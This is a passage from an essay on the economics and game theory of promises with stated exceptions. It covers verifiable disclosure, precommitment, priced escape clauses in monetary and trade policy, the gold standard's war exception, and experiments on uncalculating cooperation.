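People lie less than the theory suggests, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge. Bhattacharya, Nielsen and Sengupta cite several earlier experiments in which unenforceable promises were informative and increased cooperation. If opportunists dislike telling an outright lie, some of them will avoid a flat promise even when it would get them a loan. They will look for wording they can keep to on a technicality, such as a promise with an exception. Case B can therefore hold when people dislike lying, even if it would not hold if people lied freely.

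Some evidence for this comes from the television game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk and then secretly choose whether to split a sum of money or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The sums averaged over $20,000, according to *Split or Steal* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012). *Malleable Lies* (2019) examined what contestants said before choosing, on the theory that people who mean to steal prefer statements they can later interpret as true. Contestants who made conditional statements or only implied that they would split were less likely to split than those who said outright that they would.

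That is the pattern of Case B, with much higher stakes than in most laboratory experiments. This doesn't mean Ruth should distrust a borrower who mentions his bank. Listeners can think of few innocent reasons for a contestant to attach a condition to his promise, because the choice is entirely his own and no bank failure or sick child could stop him from keeping it. People who borrow for a year have many such reasons.

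### When silence counts as bad news

Everything so far assumes that the borrower can say whatever he likes. A second body of theory, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to two papers from 1981, assumes that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. It reaches the far more optimistic conclusion that listeners learn everything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so he cannot get away with a false label. If he labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he leaves a box unlabeled, the buyer concludes it is empty.

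Companies can come to disclose their exceptions in the same way. Suppose four insurers sell flood cover, and their policies exclude none, one, two and three of the ways a house can flood. If no insurer mentions exclusions, a customer who knows this range but not which policy is which expects an average of 1.5. The insurer with no exclusions will want to advertise that. The average among the three silent insurers is then 2, so the insurer with one exclusion does better to disclose it. That raises the average to 2.5, so the insurer with two discloses them as well. The last can stay silent, but customers now know that its policy has three. Here, stating an exception improves the customer's opinion of the insurer, because the customer would have assumed more exclusions if it had stayed silent.

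Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman leaves nothing out. Both arguments hold even if the buyer has no experience of the seller. Ruth had to know how opportunists talk before she could interpret an exception, but a buyer of apples only has to think about what the seller would gain by keeping quiet.

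The argument depends on claims that someone can check. Grossman points out that a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" tells a patient nothing, because nobody could establish what "best" means. Milgrom's buyer must also be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, which amounts to verifying that he has reported everything he knows. Insurers come close to meeting both conditions, because they print the exclusions in the policy and a court can refuse to recognise any others.

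Ruth's borrower can't meet the second condition because, even if he has no exceptions beyond those he has mentioned, he has no document that proves it. He can say that he has no others, but an opportunist can falsely say the same. If Ruth took silence as a sign of hidden exceptions, she would turn away the 200 firm borrowers, who are silent because they have nothing to disclose. Grossman's remedy for qualities that buyers cannot check is a warranty, which makes the seller pay if the product fails, but that replaces talk with something that costs money.

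Someone who could prove what he knows may have an innocent reason not to. Farrell and Rabin imagine that Sally knows which of two tasks a company should do. If she reveals it, the company will hire her to do that task, but if she doesn't, it will hire her as a better-paid manager to choose. She prefers to stay quiet whichever task is right, so the company can infer nothing from her silence. Similarly, a borrower who won't discuss what he would do if his wife fell ill may think it is none of Ruth's business, and a reliable man is as likely to feel that way as an unreliable one.

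Time is also limited, so nobody could list every circumstance in which he would or wouldn't repay £100. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and shows that the salesman may report the most favourable ones while the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reports. If a borrower chooses three examples to reassure Ruth, she should suppose that he chose the three that sounded best.

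### Precise exceptions and the reading of a record

A precise exception may do little for Ruth when she first hears it, but it helps her interpret what the borrower does afterwards. In Case B, 200 people state an exception, and half of them are opportunists. Suppose that one borrower in twenty has an emergency, and that both kinds default when it happens. Another 35 opportunists default without any emergency. That makes 45 defaults, five of them by honest people in real trouble.

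If the exception was "unless I lose my job", Ruth can telephone the employer to check. Ten of the 45 defaults fall within it, five from each kind of borrower, so a man who defaults after losing his job is as likely to be honest as he was before. The other 35 all come from opportunists. If the exception was "unless something serious comes up", Ruth can't separate the two groups. She sees 45 similar defaults, each with a sad story, and the chance that any one borrower is honest is five in 45, or about 11%.

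The honest man gains the most from stating his exception precisely. After a genuine emergency, he keeps his standing if he named that emergency in advance and can show that it happened, but loses nearly all of his standing if he spoke vaguely. The opportunist does better with vague wording, but only slightly if Ruth reasons carefully. He gains far more from people who are kinder or less careful than she is, since they may accept his story and lend to him again.

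Ruth can also learn from repayments. Of the same 200 people, 95 honest borrowers and 60 opportunists repay their first loan. If each type repays at the same rate next time, someone who repaid the first loan has about an 81% chance of repaying again, compared with 77.5% before that loan. One repaid loan is therefore enough to move a borrower she would have refused just past her threshold.

Lenders to governments sort borrowers in a similar way. Michael Tomz studied three centuries of international debt and argues that countries gain or lose reputation when they act contrary to what investors expect. *Debt Default and History*, a review of his book, describes three kinds of borrower. "Stalwarts" always pay, "fair-weather" borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and "lemons" fail to pay in bad times and sometimes in good times too. Investors should therefore learn little when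 a government they already regard as fair-weather defaults in a slump, and a great deal if it defaults in a boom. They can tell the two cases apart because everyone can see a slump. A family emergency is usually private, so an individual who wants the same treatment needs to name something that others can check.

Precise wording doesn't help when nobody else can observe the trigger, as with Tom's migraines. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019), which reports an experiment on fraudulent announcements, separates lies that investors could detect afterwards from lies that stayed deniable. If only the borrower sees his bills, a false claim that he defaulted because of "expenses above £640 in March" is deniable, however exact the figure.

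A precise exception can also be too narrow. If his house burns down and the only exception he named was losing his job, Ruth may reasonably ask why he didn't mention fires. She may then treat his default as a broken promise, though she would have excused it before he named any exception. He could protect himself by adding "or anything equally bad". Ruth would then have to judge whether the fire was as bad as losing his job, but she would have something to compare it with.

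## Precommitment and exits that carry a price

People who make commitments can offer something like Grossman's warranty. An agent can precommit, which means acting now to make breaking his word later impossible or subject to a penalty, instead of describing what he would do on the day. Ruth then needs to know much less about his character, because even an opportunist will keep his word if he has no other option.

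### Ropes and resolutions

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the model case of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. He added that the earlier act must set up some causal process in the outside world. Ulysses's ropes do this because they will hold him even if he changes his mind. A sailor who merely resolves to ignore the singing sets up no such process, and his resolution may fail once he hears it.

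Ulysses bound himself to control his own behaviour. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can also gain by giving up options because of how others will respond. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper dare not believe him, because once free he would have every reason to talk. Schelling suggested that the captive confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he talked, and giving the kidnapper that power may save the captive's life. Schelling saw the "right" to be sued in the same way, since few people would lend to a company that they could not take to court.

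A captive who only says he won't talk can still talk, and the kidnapper must guess whether he will. The captive's intentions matter far less if he has made talking ruinous for himself, but the kidnapper has to know that he has. A guilty secret would do nothing to get the captive released if he kept it to himself, whereas Ulysses's ropes would have held him even if nobody had seen them.

Who hears a declaration can affect how hard it is to go back on. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes to a priest in front of their relatives. The pair at dinner can later disagree about what, if anything, they promised, while the couple in church can't. Either spouse could still leave, but would have to face the relatives. Lohmann also gives the example of a general who destroys the bridge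 behind his army, which makes retreat physically impossible. Most commitments between people are more like the wedding, in that people can break them but face consequences for doing so.

### What a rope costs

If Ulysses's ship had caught fire, he would have had a good reason to ask for release, but his crew, with wax in their ears, would have tightened the ropes. A binding that nobody can undo prevents release for good reasons as well as bad ones, even when everyone it was meant to protect wants it undone.

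Suppose Tom has agreed to help Ruth move on Saturday. He leaves £1,000 with a solicitor, with irrevocable instructions to give it to a charity unless he spends the day carrying her boxes. On Friday the sale of her new house falls through. If Tom had only promised, Ruth could release him with a phone call, but she can't change the solicitor's instructions. He will lose the £1,000 unless he spends Saturday carrying her boxes, even though she no longer needs the help.

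People who foresee this kind of trouble may decline to bind themselves at all. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers hold back from strong exchange-rate commitments because the penalty for departing from a commitment grows with its strength. Someone who insists on a binding commitment may therefore get no commitment at all.

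One remedy is to list the exceptions in advance, but the list can be hard to complete. Lohmann considers a central bank instructed to hold inflation at two per cent. Everyone would want the bank to deviate in a recession, a bank run, a natural disaster or a war, "and much besides". But that last phrase could come to include helping the government in the months before an election.

### Letting the agent buy his way out

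An escape clause permits departure from a rule in specified circumstances, often at a price. If the price is high enough, the two sides may not need to define those circumstances in much detail. They agree on the price in advance. If some event later changes what the agent would gain by breaking his word, he compares that gain with the price and leaves only if the gain is larger. Nobody has to judge whether his emergency was genuine, because he won't pay £80 to avoid a £10 loss.

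The price required depends on who receives it. Suppose Ruth pays £80 for a van that she can't cancel. If Tom comes, the move leaves her £20 better off, and if he doesn't, she has wasted the £80. These are the same stakes as in her loan, so without compensation she needs the probability that he comes to be at least 0.8. On Saturday morning Tom will discover what staying away would be worth to him, and every amount between £0 and £100 is equally likely. He has agreed to pay £c if he stays away, so he comes whenever staying away is worth less than £c to him, which has a probability of c/100.

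If the money goes to a charity, Ruth's average result is

20 × c/100 − 80 × (1 − c/100) = c − 80.

She should rely on him only if c is at least 80. If Tom pays Ruth instead, she still gains £20 when he comes, but she loses only 80 − c when he doesn't. Her average result becomes

20 × c/100 − (80 − c) × (1 − c/100) = 2c − 80 − c²/100.

This is at least zero only if c² − 200c + 8,000 ≤ 0, or equivalently (100 − c)² ≤ 2,000. For prices up to £100, c must therefore be at least 100 − √2,000, or about 55.3.

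When Tom uses the exit, he gains his benefit minus the price, and when he doesn't, he gains nothing from it. His average gain over all possible Saturdays is (100 − c)²/200.

| Price of staying away | Chance that Tom comes | Ruth's average if a charity is paid | Ruth's average if she is paid | Average value of the exit to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 40% | −£40 | −£16 | £18 |
| £55.30 | 55.3% | −£24.70 | £0 | £10 |
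| £80 | 80% | £0 | £16 | £2 |
| £100 | 100% | £20 | £20 | £0 |

At a price of £55.30, Tom lets Ruth down on almost half of all Saturdays, but she can still rely on him without losing out overall if she receives the money. Tom also does better than he would at the lowest price she could accept if the money went to a charity, since his exit is worth £10 to him instead of £2. Two people making such a deal therefore have good reason to have the payment go to the person who relies on the commitment.

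A payment of £100 would leave Ruth as well off as if Tom had come. If someone unexpectedly offered him £500 for a day's work, he could pay her £100 and keep £400. Legal theorists call it efficient breach when breaking a contract and paying compensation produces more than performing it would. If the price were above £100, Ruth would profit from Tom's absence and might make it harder for him to come, for example by delaying telling him where she had parked the van.

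The calculation assumes that only the price keeps Tom to his word. In a field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini persuaded some day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness went up, and it stayed up after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for the time. Tom might react the same way. If guilt alone deters him as much as a £90 fee would, he comes nine times in ten and Ruth gains £10 on average. If a £50 fee removes that guilt, he comes only half the time, and she loses £5 on average even though he pays her whenever he stays away. A low price can therefore be worse than none when the person making the promise takes promises seriously.

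### A central bank that the government can overrule

Governments have a similar difficulty when they promise to keep inflation low. Once workers and firms have signed wage contracts based on that promise, a government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers and firms know this, so they allow for higher inflation in their contracts, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A government can reduce the problem by giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But that banker will also do too little to protect jobs in a severe economic shock.

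In 1992 Lohmann proposed a model in which the government can overrule such a banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the banker does as he likes, because no government would accept the penalty to win a minor disagreement. If a shock is large enough, overruling him becomes worthwhile. He foresees this and gives way just far enough to prevent it, so the government gets relief in a catastrophe without overruling him. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes the bank as responding proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

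The penalty for overruling the central banker has to be more than zero but not infinite. Without a penalty, the government would overrule the banker whenever it liked, and people would expect high inflation again. If the penalty were infinite, the country would be stuck with a banker who cared too little about jobs, even in the worst recession. Lohmann showed that with a well-chosen penalty, the arrangement does better than either a strict banker whom nobody can overrule or a banker who shares the public's preferences.

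Lohmann takes the cost as given in the model and tries to explain where it comes from in her 2003 essay. Politicians can usually abolish an institution they created, but she thinks their audience makes them reluctant to do so. When a government dismisses a central banker, the news makes the front pages and voters can punish the government at the next election. If the bank misses a money supply target, only specialists notice, because hardly any voters know the target exists. But voters can distinguish very few situations from one another, so they may punish a justified departure as harshly as a cynical one. The penalty for using an exception therefore depends partly on whether the audience can recognise the circumstances that justify it.

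### Paying to leave a trade agreement for a while

Governments that sign trade agreements know they will sometimes come under intense pressure to protect an industry at home, but they don't know when. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. Both do well if both comply, but each could do better for a while by raising its own barriers. In every period, an unforeseen economic or political change alters how much a government would gain by doing so. B is this gain, and k is the agreed penalty for using the escape clause.

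If B is less than k, the government keeps its barriers low. If B is greater, it raises them, pays k openly, and returns to the agreement in the next period. Its partner doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the same clause later. A government that raises its barriers without paying ends the cooperation permanently. The penalty also has a ceiling, K, at which a government would be equally willing to pay and stay or to leave permanently. If the countries set k above K, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement.

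If the penalty for escaping is too low, governments escape so often that they hardly cooperate, and if it is too high, the agreement looks strict until it collapses. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries would choose a penalty between the two, and that an agreement with such an escape clause is at least as good for both as one without it. They also argue that it is easier to negotiate, since neither government has to fear that a bad bargain will bind it forever.

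Tom's arrangement with Ruth did not settle who would make him pay. In the trade model, nobody has to force a government to pay the penalty, because it will pay if it wants the other country to cooperate next year. The international organisation only has to tell its members who has paid. This works only for agents who expect to need each other again, and Hobbes's reply to the Foole had the same weakness.

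The record of world trade is consistent with the claim that exits with smaller penalties are used more often. Under Article XIX of the GATT, a government could restrict imports that were seriously injuring one of its industries, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Governments invoked the article only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970. Negotiators later tried to draw governments back to Article XIX by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of a restriction. Article XIX also required stronger proof of injury, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

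Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties seldom contain clauses of this kind, although some let a country withdraw altogether. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer sudden demands from voters and firms over missiles than over imports. It may also be because some harms are hard to compensate for afterwards. A country can lower a tariff again after two years, but it might not give up the weapons it built while a treaty was suspended. Hobbes's allies were in an even worse position, because if a man deserted them during an attack, they might all be killed and could not be compensated.

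### When people expect the exit

In both models the trouble comes from outside, and the clause only affects how a government responds to it. With an exchange-rate peg, the expectation of a devaluation can help cause one. A government that pegs its currency promises to keep it at a fixed rate against another, but may reserve the right to devalue in a crisis, though doing so would hurt it politically. If workers and lenders expect a devaluation, workers demand higher wages to cover the higher price of imports, and lenders demand higher interest. Firms then struggle to sell their goods at the old exchange rate, unemployment rises, and the peg becomes more painful to keep. The government may then devalue in a year when it would otherwise have had no reason to.

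In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997), Obstfeld accepts that a well-designed escape clause can in principle raise a society's welfare. But he warns that imposing a political penalty on politicians who devalue can also lead to far worse outcomes than an irrevocably fixed exchange rate would.

A hypothetical example shows how one clause can have both effects. Suppose keeping the peg costs a government between 0 and 100 in an ordinary year and 500 in a war, while devaluing costs it 110. If people expect a devaluation only in wartime, the government keeps the peg through every ordinary year, and they are right. Now suppose everyone becomes convinced that a devaluation is coming this year, and their wage demands and interest rates add 120 to the cost of keeping the peg. Keeping it now costs at least 120 even in an ordinary year, while devaluing still costs 110. The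 government therefore devalues, as people expected, and the exit it reserved for wars has caused a crisis in peacetime.

In this example, a higher penalty for devaluing would solve the problem. If the penalty were 130, the government would keep the peg in the quietest tenth of ordinary years even if everyone expected it to devalue. People would notice and become a little less certain of a devaluation, which would make the peg easier to keep and a devaluation less likely still, until only a war could bring one about. The government could still devalue in a war, because 130 is far below 500. But the penalty comes from voters' anger, which a government can't set at 130 and announce. If investors think the penalty might be only 110, the panic can start anyway.

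In 1992 Britain and Italy abandoned the Exchange Rate Mechanism, in which European governments kept their currencies within agreed bands and could renegotiate the rates. Rosendorff and Milner argue that the system broke down because it had become less tolerant of renegotiation as its members prepared for a single currency. Obstfeld's model suggests that investors who expected an exit could have helped force one. The two explanations are compatible, because the penalty for leaving may have been severe enough to deter governments from small, early adjustments but not severe enough to convince investors that they would never make a large one.

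### The gold standard's exception for war

For most of the nineteenth century, the British government let people exchange its money for gold at a fixed price, and many other governments later did the same. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the leading countries understood this commitment to contain an exception for major wars. A government could suspend payment in gold, print money and borrow, as long as it restored payment at the old price once the emergency had passed. Britain suspended payment in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed in 1821. The United States issued paper money during the Civil War and returned to the old price of $20.67 an ounce in 1879. Britain returned to its old price again in 1925, after the far more expensive First World War.

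The exception was wide, and lenders knew that governments would use it. Yet lenders kept lending to these countries on good terms. Several features of the exception help explain why it didn't have the effect that Obstfeld describes.

Lenders could not trigger the wartime exception by expecting a suspension, whereas they can weaken a currency by expecting a devaluation. In peacetime the exception did not apply, so a government that stopped paying would have suffered the full consequences of breaking its word. Everyone could also see whether there was a war. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, stress that the emergency had to be well understood and not caused by the monetary authorities. They think governments may also have had an exception for financial crises, but that using it would have aroused more suspicion because outsiders would have found it harder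 to tell who had caused the crisis.

The promise to return at the old price also mattered. An investor who expects a permanent devaluation should sell today, and by selling he helps to bring it about. If he expects the currency to recover its full value, he can wait, and may even buy more while it is cheap. After the Civil War, American investors accepted lower interest on bonds that paid in paper dollars than on bonds that paid in gold, because they expected the paper to rise. The return also made the exit painful, because governments had to bring prices down again after the war, which hurt farmers and debtors. People could judge whether a government had meant what it said by its willingness to do this.

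Bordo and Kydland concede that an ideal rule would contain many more exceptions. But each added exception would make it harder for the public to tell whether a government was following the rule or making excuses. So they think a practical rule may include only the most important exception, even though such a rule will sometimes bind a government that ought to be free to depart from it.

Italy's government stretched the exception. It suspended payment in 1866, when it went to war with Austria, but stayed off gold until 1883 while it ran large budget deficits. During those years it paid over two percentage points more than France to borrow. The difference fell almost to zero after Italy resumed payment, and rose again when it suspended payment in 1894 without a war.

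Even the countries with the best records don't fit the rule perfectly. Britain's suspension in 1797 followed a run on the banks by people who feared a French invasion, so their expectations helped drain the gold. After the fighting ended in 1815, the Bank of England repeatedly asked for more time, and Bordo and Kydland count these delays as departures from the rule. France returned to gold in 1928 at a small fraction of its pre-war rate. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* counts 38 suspensions, of which 24, or about 63 per cent, ended in a return without devaluation. That is well short of the 80 per cent Ruth needs for her loan. A lender had to consider which government was suspending and what it had done after its last war.

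The Bretton Woods system, which governed exchange rates after the Second World War, had a much vaguer exception. Members could change their rates in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term whose meaning even economists disputed, and nobody expected them to return to the old rate later.

A borrower could follow either model. If he tells Ruth, "I will stop paying if I lose my job, and pay everything I owe when I find another," she can check whether he is working, and her doubts won't affect whether he keeps his job. If he says, "I may need to renegotiate if the payments become too hard," she may ask for more interest to cover the risk, which will make the payments harder.

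## Keeping a commitment without looking at what it costs

When Tom can pay to get out of a promise, he spends Saturday morning working out what staying away would be worth to him. If the price is set correctly, Ruth has no reason to mind. Without a price, she might distrust him for calculating, even when he decides to come. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. We are impressed by those who agree at once and suspicious of those who ask how long it is first. One reason, suggested by the biologist Robert Trivers in 1971, is that someone who behaves well because of a calculation may cheat when the calculation comes out differently.

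This suspicion seems to count against anyone who states an override condition, since they appear to admit that they calculate. Hoffman and colleagues modeled it as a game, so we can work out when the suspicion is justified.

### The envelope game

Two players play a game that may last many rounds. At the start of each round, chance decides how much the first player would gain by defecting, which means letting the second player down. This temptation is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p, and a sealed envelope contains a note saying which. The first player chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If she continues, there is another round with probability w.

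If the first player cooperates, he gets a and the second player gets b. If he defects, he gets L when the temptation is low and H when it is high, while she gets d, which is a loss. The game assumes that H > L > a > 0, so he always gains in the short run by defecting. It also assumes that low temptations are more common than high ones, and that

p × b + (1 − p) × d < 0.

A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low therefore does her more harm than good, which means p is below her reliance threshold.

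Suppose Ruth has a flower stall, and Tom drives her stock to the market every Saturday. Each delivery is worth £10 to him and £20 to her, but if he doesn't turn up, she loses £80 of flowers. Other traders would pay for his van. On three Saturdays in four their best offer would bring him £20, and on the fourth £200. He can find out what they would offer by phoning round, but the traders gossip, so Ruth would hear that he had asked. For reasons neither of them controls, the arrangement has a 0.9 chance of surviving from one Saturday to the next, so it lasts ten Saturdays on average and is worth £100 to Tom if he always delivers.

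| Tom's policy | His average if Ruth drops him for phoning round or not delivering | His average if she drops him only for not delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Never phone, always deliver | £100 | £100 |
| Phone, but always deliver | £10 | £100 |
| Phone, and deliver only when the offer is low | £57.50 | £177 |
| Never deliver | £65 | £65 |

If Ruth cares only whether Tom delivers, his best policy is to phone round every week and abandon her the first time someone offers £200. She then loses about £15 on average and would have been better off without him. If she drops him as soon as she hears that he has phoned round, his best policy is not to do it, and he makes £100 while she makes £200.

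That pair of policies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone, as long as

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × L + (1 − p) × H.

The left side is the £100 that the arrangement is worth to Tom, and the right side is the average temptation, £65. Only the average matters, because Tom loses Ruth if he phones round, whatever he learns. For a partner who looks every time and still cooperates, the condition is a/(1 − w) ≥ H, where H is the highest temptation. Tom would fail it, because he would know when the £200 was on offer, and £100 isn't enough to hold him. So when the relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the highest, Ruth can count on a driver only if he doesn't look.

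Because Tom doesn't look, he delivers flowers on a quarter of Saturdays when he could have had £200. That is more than he can expect from all his future deliveries, so if he knew, he would do better to leave. He still comes out ahead over time, because Ruth would not keep a driver who left on those days.

This works only for some temptations. With the same payoffs, p has to be between about 0.56 and 0.8. If £200 offers came on more than about 44% of Saturdays, the average temptation would exceed £100, and Tom would do better to let Ruth down without phoning. If they came on fewer than one Saturday in five, she could put up with a driver who took them. She also wouldn't need to care about his phone calls if the best offer were only £90, because he would turn it down to keep an arrangement worth £100.

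### Dropping someone who has delivered

Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that a partner will look, Ruth does better to pay attention to whether he does. If Tom phones round on a Saturday and then delivers anyway, he probably delivered only because offers were low that week. This gives Ruth a reason to drop him, even though she has lost nothing and may seem to have no wish to carry out her threat.

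Most people feel that the question about the number of pages is a bit rude, without reasoning out why. To see whether such feelings could spread without anyone calculating, Hoffman and colleagues simulated two populations in which more successful strategies became more common. They started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of a. Some populations ended with the first players always defecting, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. In others, the first players all cooperated, and either none or only some of them looked.

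Where nobody looked, some second players would still have tolerated looking, but a minimum share had to be unwilling to. In Tom's case, that share is about 64 per cent of the stallholders he might work for. If fewer than that would drop a driver for phoning round, he would gain by doing it. Ruth's objection to phoning round protects her only if most of her neighbours share it.

The theory also assumes that nobody can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people give themselves away through their questions and how long they take. This assumes less than Gauthier does, because Ruth only has to notice a phone call instead of judging a whole disposition. But Tom could ask a friend to make the call. A trader could also ring him with an offer of £200, and he would know about it without having looked.

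### A promise that comes due once

Ruth's loan happens only once, so the borrower has no future deliveries to protect. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) changes the order of moves to cover such cases. The second player sees whether the first has looked, then decides whether to go ahead before the first player acts. If she withdraws, both get nothing. The low temptation is now smaller than the reward for cooperating (H > a > L), so a purely selfish first player would cooperate when the temptation was low.

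Suppose the borrower will make £40 from the loan if he repays it. If he defaults, he makes £100 when he can get away with it and nothing when he can't. Let p be the chance that he can't. Ruth's stakes are the usual £20 and £80. The solution has three ranges:

- If p is at least −d/(b − d), which is 80/100 or 0.8, the borrower looks, Ruth lends anyway, and he repays only when he can't get away with defaulting.
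- If p is below 0.8 but at least (H − a)/(H − L), which is 60/100 or 0.6, he doesn't look, and she lends and gets her money back.
- If p is below 0.6, she lends to nobody.

At p = 0.7, for example, a borrower who hasn't looked makes £30 on average by defaulting and £40 by repaying, so he repays. A borrower who has looked defaults three times in ten, and Ruth loses £10 on average by lending to him.

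The upper limit is again Ruth's reliance threshold. It is much higher for Hobbes's allies, whose threshold was 0.99. They should turn away a man who would check whether he could gain by deserting, even if he would gain in only one attack in fifty. Hilbe and colleagues add that refusing to look is most useful when the largest temptations come when defection does the most harm, as they do for a man deciding whether to slip away from a siege.

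The loan fits the model badly, because in the model the borrower can't look once Ruth has lent him the money. In reality he has a year to notice whether he could get away with not repaying her, so she can't infer much about what he will know in December from the fact that he didn't ask in January. The argument suits promises that come due quickly, or temptations like the traders' offers that take some visible effort to discover.

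### Whether stating an exception is a way of looking

If Tom says, "I'll deliver unless I get a much better offer," he more or less tells Ruth that he will find out what the offers are. This is the third policy in the table, and at these stakes she should find another driver. Hobbes's man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers announces the same policy to them, and they have far more to lose than Ruth.

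But Ruth sees whether Tom opens the envelope, whereas a driver can say anything about better offers, or nothing, whether or not he looks at them. The game gives her a reason to prefer drivers who don't look, but no reason to think that drivers who never mention better offers don't look.

Thinking about exceptions in advance also doesn't amount to looking. In the game, Tom knows from the start how often the high offers come and how large they are, and his decision to leave the phone alone depends on this. A man who has already decided which few events would stop him from delivering may have less to weigh on the day than one who has never considered the matter. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that discussing a prenuptial agreement damages a couple's relationship because it shows that someone is looking at the costs. People may well take it that way, but in Hoffman and colleagues' own model,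 agreeing what would happen in a divorce is closer to learning the odds than to opening an envelope.

The likeness is weakest when the condition concerns harm to someone else. The envelope holds only what Tom would gain. If he says, "I'd leave your flowers at the roadside to take an injured cyclist to hospital," he doesn't need to check any offers, and he may lose money by stopping. Hoffman and colleagues think we want people to weigh the costs to us but not those to themselves. For example, before invading a country, we would like politicians to consider how many people will die, but not how the invasion will affect their chances of re-election.

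A two-player game leaves out the cyclist. Ruth still loses £80 if Tom stops to help him, but Tom is hardly ever likely to come across an injured cyclist. The exception also gives her no reason to think he would desert her for £200, though some listeners distrust people for accepting any exception to a moral rule. If Tom instead promised never to stop for anyone, Ruth's flowers would be slightly safer, but the cyclist would go without his help. Hoffman and colleagues notice a similar problem with taboos on weighing certain things against each other. People who uphold the taboo gain a reputation for trustworthiness, while the rest of society is worse off.

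Tom's exception does become a problem if Ruth can't check it, because a driver who took the £200 could also say he had stopped for a cyclist. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models how people judge someone who may or may not have had a good excuse for failing to contribute to a joint project. In the model, contributing earns trust because it is evidence that the person will make a sacrifice again later, regardless of the good the contribution does. Where loyalty is in doubt, observers may therefore demand that people show it through a sacrifice, even if they claim a legitimate excuse.

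### Experiments on people who look

Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read stories about people who returned lost wallets, and thought better of those who didn't hesitate. This is some evidence that people dislike hesitation, but the participants had nothing at stake when they judged the characters, and their opinions don't show whether hesitant people really are less reliable.

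In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested both points with money. In each experiment, a participant could first pay to help someone. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to that participant, who chose how much to give back. In the first experiment, the researchers recorded whether participants chose to find out exactly what helping would cost before they decided. In the second, they told participants the cost and recorded how long they thought before deciding. In both experiments, participants were more likely to help without calculating when the observer would learn how they had decided. Observers trusted these helpers more than the calculating ones, and were right to, because these helpers gave back more.

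The result has had a mixed record since. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 studies from the journal that had published it. They used an average of 1,019 participants per study, compared with 292 in the originals, and aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. FORRT's entry on *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* in an online atlas of replications lists the replication of Jordan and colleagues' study as a failure. A replication counted as a success only if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, so a failure could mean either a much smaller effect or none. Each replication also tested only one hypothesis, while Jordan and colleagues had reported several findings.

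Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of people, after a journal had accepted their plan. Participants heard about a player who had trusted a partner with 10p and got nothing back. They had 10p themselves and could spend some of it to give this player 15p. They knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and could check the exact figure, which was always 5p. An observer with another 10p then decided how much to send the participant. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the participant chose what share to return.

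When observers couldn't see whether participants had checked, 78 per cent of participants checked, compared with 69 per cent when observers could. So people seem to think that checking looks bad. Helpers who hadn't checked also returned more of what they received, 48.7 per cent compared with 43.5 per cent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But observers sent only slightly more of their money to helpers who hadn't checked (63.4 per cent) than to those who had (60.6 per cent). This difference was not statistically significant, although a second type of analysis planned in advance favoured a real effect. Among observers who had understood the instructions well, the gap was about twice as large and just reached significance.

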